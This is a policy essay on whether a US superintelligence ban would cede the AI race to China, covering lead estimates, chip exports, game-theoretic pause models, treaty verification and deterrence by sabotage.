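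Wu's speech makes it hard to claim that nobody in China wants superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence about the Chinese state. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and an ambitious goal helps to sell it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes China's national strategy as "fast follow": stay a year or two behind the best American models, catch up on chips over about a decade, and use AI more widely than the Americans do. He thinks Chinese leaders wouldn't be so relaxed about the gap if they believed in runaway self-improvement. He names Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, as an exception.

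Spending and industrial policy fit that description fairly well. American private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025, against $12 billion in China. Even adding the highest estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, brings the Chinese total to less than a quarter of American private investment. China is well ahead in robots. Its factories installed about 295,000 in 2024, compared with 34,000 in the United States, according to CFR's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. The AI that runs them needs far less computing power than a frontier chatbot.

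In 2026 the Chinese government also acted in ways that seem odd for a country in an all-out race. It held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington agreed to their sale, apparently to protect Chinese chipmakers. It publicized court rulings in favor of workers who had lost their jobs to AI, which makes AI less profitable for employers. It also planned talks on AI with the United States for September. Before those talks, the Center for American Progress warned that important groups might not take up pacing AI until one of the two governments treated it as possible.

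This evidence doesn't show that China would stop if the United States did. In Lindsay's podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the common belief that China wouldn't slow down "complete BS". But if a US halt lasted long enough, China would overtake the United States through ordinary commercial development, even without racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is a good reason to doubt that the United States has to race, and it makes a mutual halt look more achievable, but it gives much less support to a unilateral one.

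The evidence could also become out of date quickly. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese government would start taking superintelligence seriously, but never claimed that it already had. Rendall and colleagues, arguing from the other side, worry that China may feel compelled to join a race if Americans keep declaring one.

### How far ahead is the United States?

In June 2026 David Sacks put the US lead over China in AI at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Independent estimates from around the same time were similar or a little lower. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives three to six months for openly released Chinese models, and cites an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first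 on an American coding leaderboard, and some commentators declared that the lead had vanished, which was premature because the leaderboard tests only coding.

These estimates compare released models. A company that uses its best model internally for months before selling it will look less advanced than it is, so the true American lead could be longer than estimated.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a two-year lead over China and feared it would have only two months. In 2026 the lead was well short of two years, and it seems to have shrunk since he wrote. He noted then that a Chinese model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. He was right that China could compete, but the United States now has less time for safety work than his plan requires.

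A rough calculation shows what a unilateral halt would do to a lead of this size. Suppose American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies continued at their current pace:

| American lead at the start | After a 6-month halt | After a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |
| 7 months | 1 month ahead | 5 months behind |
| 9 months | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |

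A halt as long as the one in the 2023 letter would use up most or all of the lead, and a year-long halt would reverse it on any of these estimates. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, though, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. Once they caught up, they would have nobody to copy and would have to make further advances on their own, with far fewer chips.

China is severely short of chips. Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI, which he thinks should give it a lead of one to two years. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller, most likely because ideas spread or Chinese companies steal them. He also cites projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. With export controls and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year. Smuggling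 at its usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and legal sales of advanced chips could reduce it to about two times.

A large stock of chips would help the United States recover from a short pause, since its companies could restart with bigger training runs than anyone else. It would help much less under an indefinite ban, because Chinese chipmakers would have years to catch up.

The military value of a few months' lead is also uncertain. The Cipher Brief calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" for war, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence might hack and disable an enemy's forces before any army had time to absorb the technology. A seven-month lead could therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast AI improves as it approaches superintelligence.

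### What safety rules would cost

Alexander argues that the American lead in computing power is so large that safety regulation can't lose the race. The main American safety laws ask large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it might spend training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%, and he allows another 1% for stricter rules later, such as outside audits. With that 2% taken out, an American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times larger.

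Regulation might even help the US keep its lead. California's SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and theft was one of the two ways Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up.

This is a strong answer to people who invoke China against every safety rule, but it doesn't settle the case of a full halt. Companies can keep training under a rule that adds 2% to the cost, whereas a halt stops training, so the United States would lose more of its lead with every month it lasted. Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. He replies that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would sign too. That may be true, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China refuses.

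Amodei's proposed law falls somewhere between the two. The delay of 360 to 540 days that Häggström calculated is longer than the lead Sacks estimates, so the lead would be lost unless Chinese companies waited too. Amodei would need either an agreement with China or a longer lead, and he hopes to get the longer lead by denying China chips.

### Should America sell China the chips?

People who want the United States to win the race disagree sharply about whether to sell chips to China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has described China as "nanoseconds behind", wants to sell them. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies will otherwise learn to make equally good chips themselves. The Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 under certain conditions. Sacks, who warns that America could lose its lead because of regulation, also worked to loosen the export controls that protect that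 lead.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, opposes selling American chips to China. Its *2028 AI leadership* urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up, and warns of an authoritarian victory won "on the back of American compute". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to allow sales "nuts". Alexander agrees. He expects China to buy American chips while developing its own, as it has with other technologies. He points out that cutting a tenfold advantage in computing power to a twofold one does far more damage than rules that cost 1% or 2%.

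According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman have explained much of the disagreement by arguing that the right policy on chips depends largely on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is close, every chip sold to China gives away part of a potentially decisive lead. If AI progress is about to level off, American companies may do better by keeping Chinese customers dependent on their products.

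Supporting chip sales to China is hard to reconcile with opposing a ban on superintelligence. If superintelligence is far enough away for the chips to be harmless, China would gain little from a ban in the meantime. If it is close enough for a ban to hand China a decisive advantage, selling China the chips to build it is very hard to defend.

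## How ban advocates answer the race argument

### Asking China to stop too

Most ban advocates want a mutual halt, and some have drafted terms for one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think a halt by the United States and China alone wouldn't be enough, because someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So they want the two countries to lead a coalition that offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposes sanctions on those that refuse to join.

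China might still refuse, which would leave the United States with the original choice between halting alone and carrying on. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign, and they suggest starting with easier steps such as sharing information.

A mutual halt also has drawbacks for the leader, even if everyone complies. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as one of them. People who see that lead as their main protection against China would be trading it for a promise to halt and the means to verify it.

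### Nobody wins with a system nobody controls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. If they are right, a superintelligence built in China wouldn't obey the Chinese government.

Few people are that certain, and the argument gets much weaker at lower probabilities. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose racing but give an example that supports it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build, since a 10% chance of disaster is better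 than a 20% chance.

The result can change if domination is less bad than extinction. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Holding back then carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of domination. Counting only these harms, the United States should hold back if it thinks domination is less than about 44% as bad as extinction.

People have disagreed about this comparison before. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in an AI race might instead follow the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

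### War, haste and what the winner does next

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage would make racing more dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, couldn't tell how close the project was, or believed it could still win.

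If China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. A project that needs enormous data centers is unlikely to stay secret. And if China still expected to win, the race would have to be close, so the United States would lack the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not stop the project, and the United States has nuclear weapons. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be most likely once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at runaway speed. Aschenbrenner expects the leader in the race to stop for safety work at that same point.

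Racing does damage even if it doesn't lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also does little good if competition keeps its developers from stopping when the results are bad.

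Supporters of racing can use Bostrom's point that safety research goes fastest once researchers can test the finished system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety also depends on laws, treaties and public debate, and that better models can't speed these up much.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. The options include hacking Chinese projects to sabotage them, bombing them, sharing the technology, and enjoying a year of very fast growth while China catches up. In 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, but no plan it was willing to carry out to keep the Soviet Union from getting them.

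Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China won't attack first, and will then either give in to intimidation or lose a war without causing more harm than Americans can accept. Gwern's question is hardest to answer for people who expect AI to advance gradually, because on their view the winner would have only a slightly better model when its lead ran out.

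### Two kinds of dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. People who think a race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The table shows what one country gets in each case, using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and Katzke and Futerman's for the trust dilemma.

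| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is stable because a country that broke it would see its payoff drop from 10 to 2. A mutual race is also stable, since a country that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification can be far from perfect. But the payoff of 10 is only illustrative, and a smaller benefit from mutual restraint would require more trust.

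Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

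### How bad a catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when pausing is in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose to pause or race, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose *C*. When *W* = 1, the winner takes everything.

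In the model, a country that pauses and still wins is perfectly safe, while one that races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability *s* = 0.85. Racing makes a country faster, and how much this improves its chance of winning depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5. Two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%.

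With *W* = 1, one country's expected payoffs are:

- 0.5 if both pause
- 0.695 − 0.1226*C* if it races and its rival pauses
- 0.182 − 0.1226*C* if it pauses and its rival races
- 0.425 − 0.15*C* if both race

If its rival pauses, the country should pause too when 0.5 > 0.695 − 0.1226*C*, which means when *C* exceeds about 1.6. If its rival races, pausing is better only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. The second threshold is so high because the reckless rival will probably win anyway, so pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while the country's own chance of a safe win drops from 42.5% to 18%.

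The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and in a trust dilemma when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each should stop regardless of what the other does. An official who considers extinction no worse than losing puts *C* at zero or below, and will race.

The general formulas use *L*, a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It should match a rival's pause when

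*C* > *LW*(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and pause alone when

*C* > *sLW*(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

A capability gap of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The thresholds then move apart:

| | Matches a pause if *C* exceeds | Pauses alone if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| The trailing country | 2.8 | 13.4 |

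The trailing country is harder to persuade because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. If both countries put *C* at 2, for example, the leader would match a pause but the trailing country would not. Making losing less terrible is one way to change its mind. For equal countries, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence with China might therefore do more good before a race than after one.

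The formulas also give the level of trust a halt needs. Two equal countries must each be about 79% confident that the other will pause when *C* = 2, but only 20% confident when *C* = 5, so governments that fear a catastrophe more can accept weaker verification.

### How far to trust the model

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Doubling the risk from racing from 15% to 30% lowers the first threshold to 0.6 but raises the second to about 21, because in this model a country that takes more risk also moves faster. The 15% is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers.

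In the model, each country moves only once, so neither can watch its rival and respond. Pausing is perfectly safe, and one country still wins if both pause. The "pause" is therefore a slower, safe way of building superintelligence rather than a ban. This probably makes the leader look too willing to stop, because it keeps its 73% chance of winning during a mutual pause, whereas its lead could disappear under a long ban.

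Two of the authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Anyone can check their algebra, but it includes a quantity, *C*, that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high, and cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so their evidence for a steady trend is weak.

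Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, reached a partly similar result with a simpler model. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

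(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For instance, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. Any shared cost above that turns the race into a coordination game, RAND's equivalent of the trust dilemma.

Unlike Roussel and colleagues, they find that a country should always race against a rival that races, because they assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful one wins. A country that halts alone therefore gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

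Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to race forever if the other cheats, as long as it can detect the cheating. The threat works best when both expect AGI to be far off and gain more from careful progress in the meantime. Agreement could therefore become harder as superintelligence gets closer, unless the danger also becomes more obvious. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

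### What inspectors could check

The MIRI draft relies on the fact that few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. It sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

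The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Governments would enforce the limits by locating existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and by tracking new ones from the factory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar system, in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier and states report where it is. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to reach the prohibited level, so one small hidden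 cluster isn't much of a threat, though many clusters training a model together would be.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, work that first required 16 chips would require only one after two and a half years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and spying. Monitoring would be easier because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but research would still be much easier to hide than a data center.

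Inspectors can't yet do several other things the treaty needs:

- They can't reliably check from a distance what a chip is doing. The draft gives them continuing physical access while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices.
- They can't be sure of finding a secret government facility, and the risk grows as more chips spread around the world.
- They would need more invasive powers if companies had already trained a model that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to start before then. Amodei's September 2026 account of AI helping to build its successors suggests that little time is left, if any.

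Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring strong enough to prove compliance often reveals too much. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favorable case for arms control, because the largest data centers are visible from satellites and states could keep them separate from military computing. But satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers with an old one, so inspectors would still have to go inside.

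Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could prevent a moratorium even if one is in both countries' interests. They cite *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack and colleagues, including Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Even a well-run ban would then only delay superintelligence, though possibly for long enough to work out how to control it.

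### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain a rival without its consent, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each country would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. No country would try to build superintelligence if all of them believed the threat.

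Deterrence doesn't require China to sign anything, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would stay stable. Companies might use AI to make their systems so secure that cyberattacks and sabotage no longer worked, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might also attack a harmless data center because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. And since bombs can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, the threat would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which of the two is more likely to cause one.

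A treaty might also need force. MIRI's draft treaty would let member countries disrupt a superintelligence project, even in a country that never signed, if sanctions failed. The main difference is that under a treaty, inspectors could visit a suspicious data center before anyone decided to bomb it.
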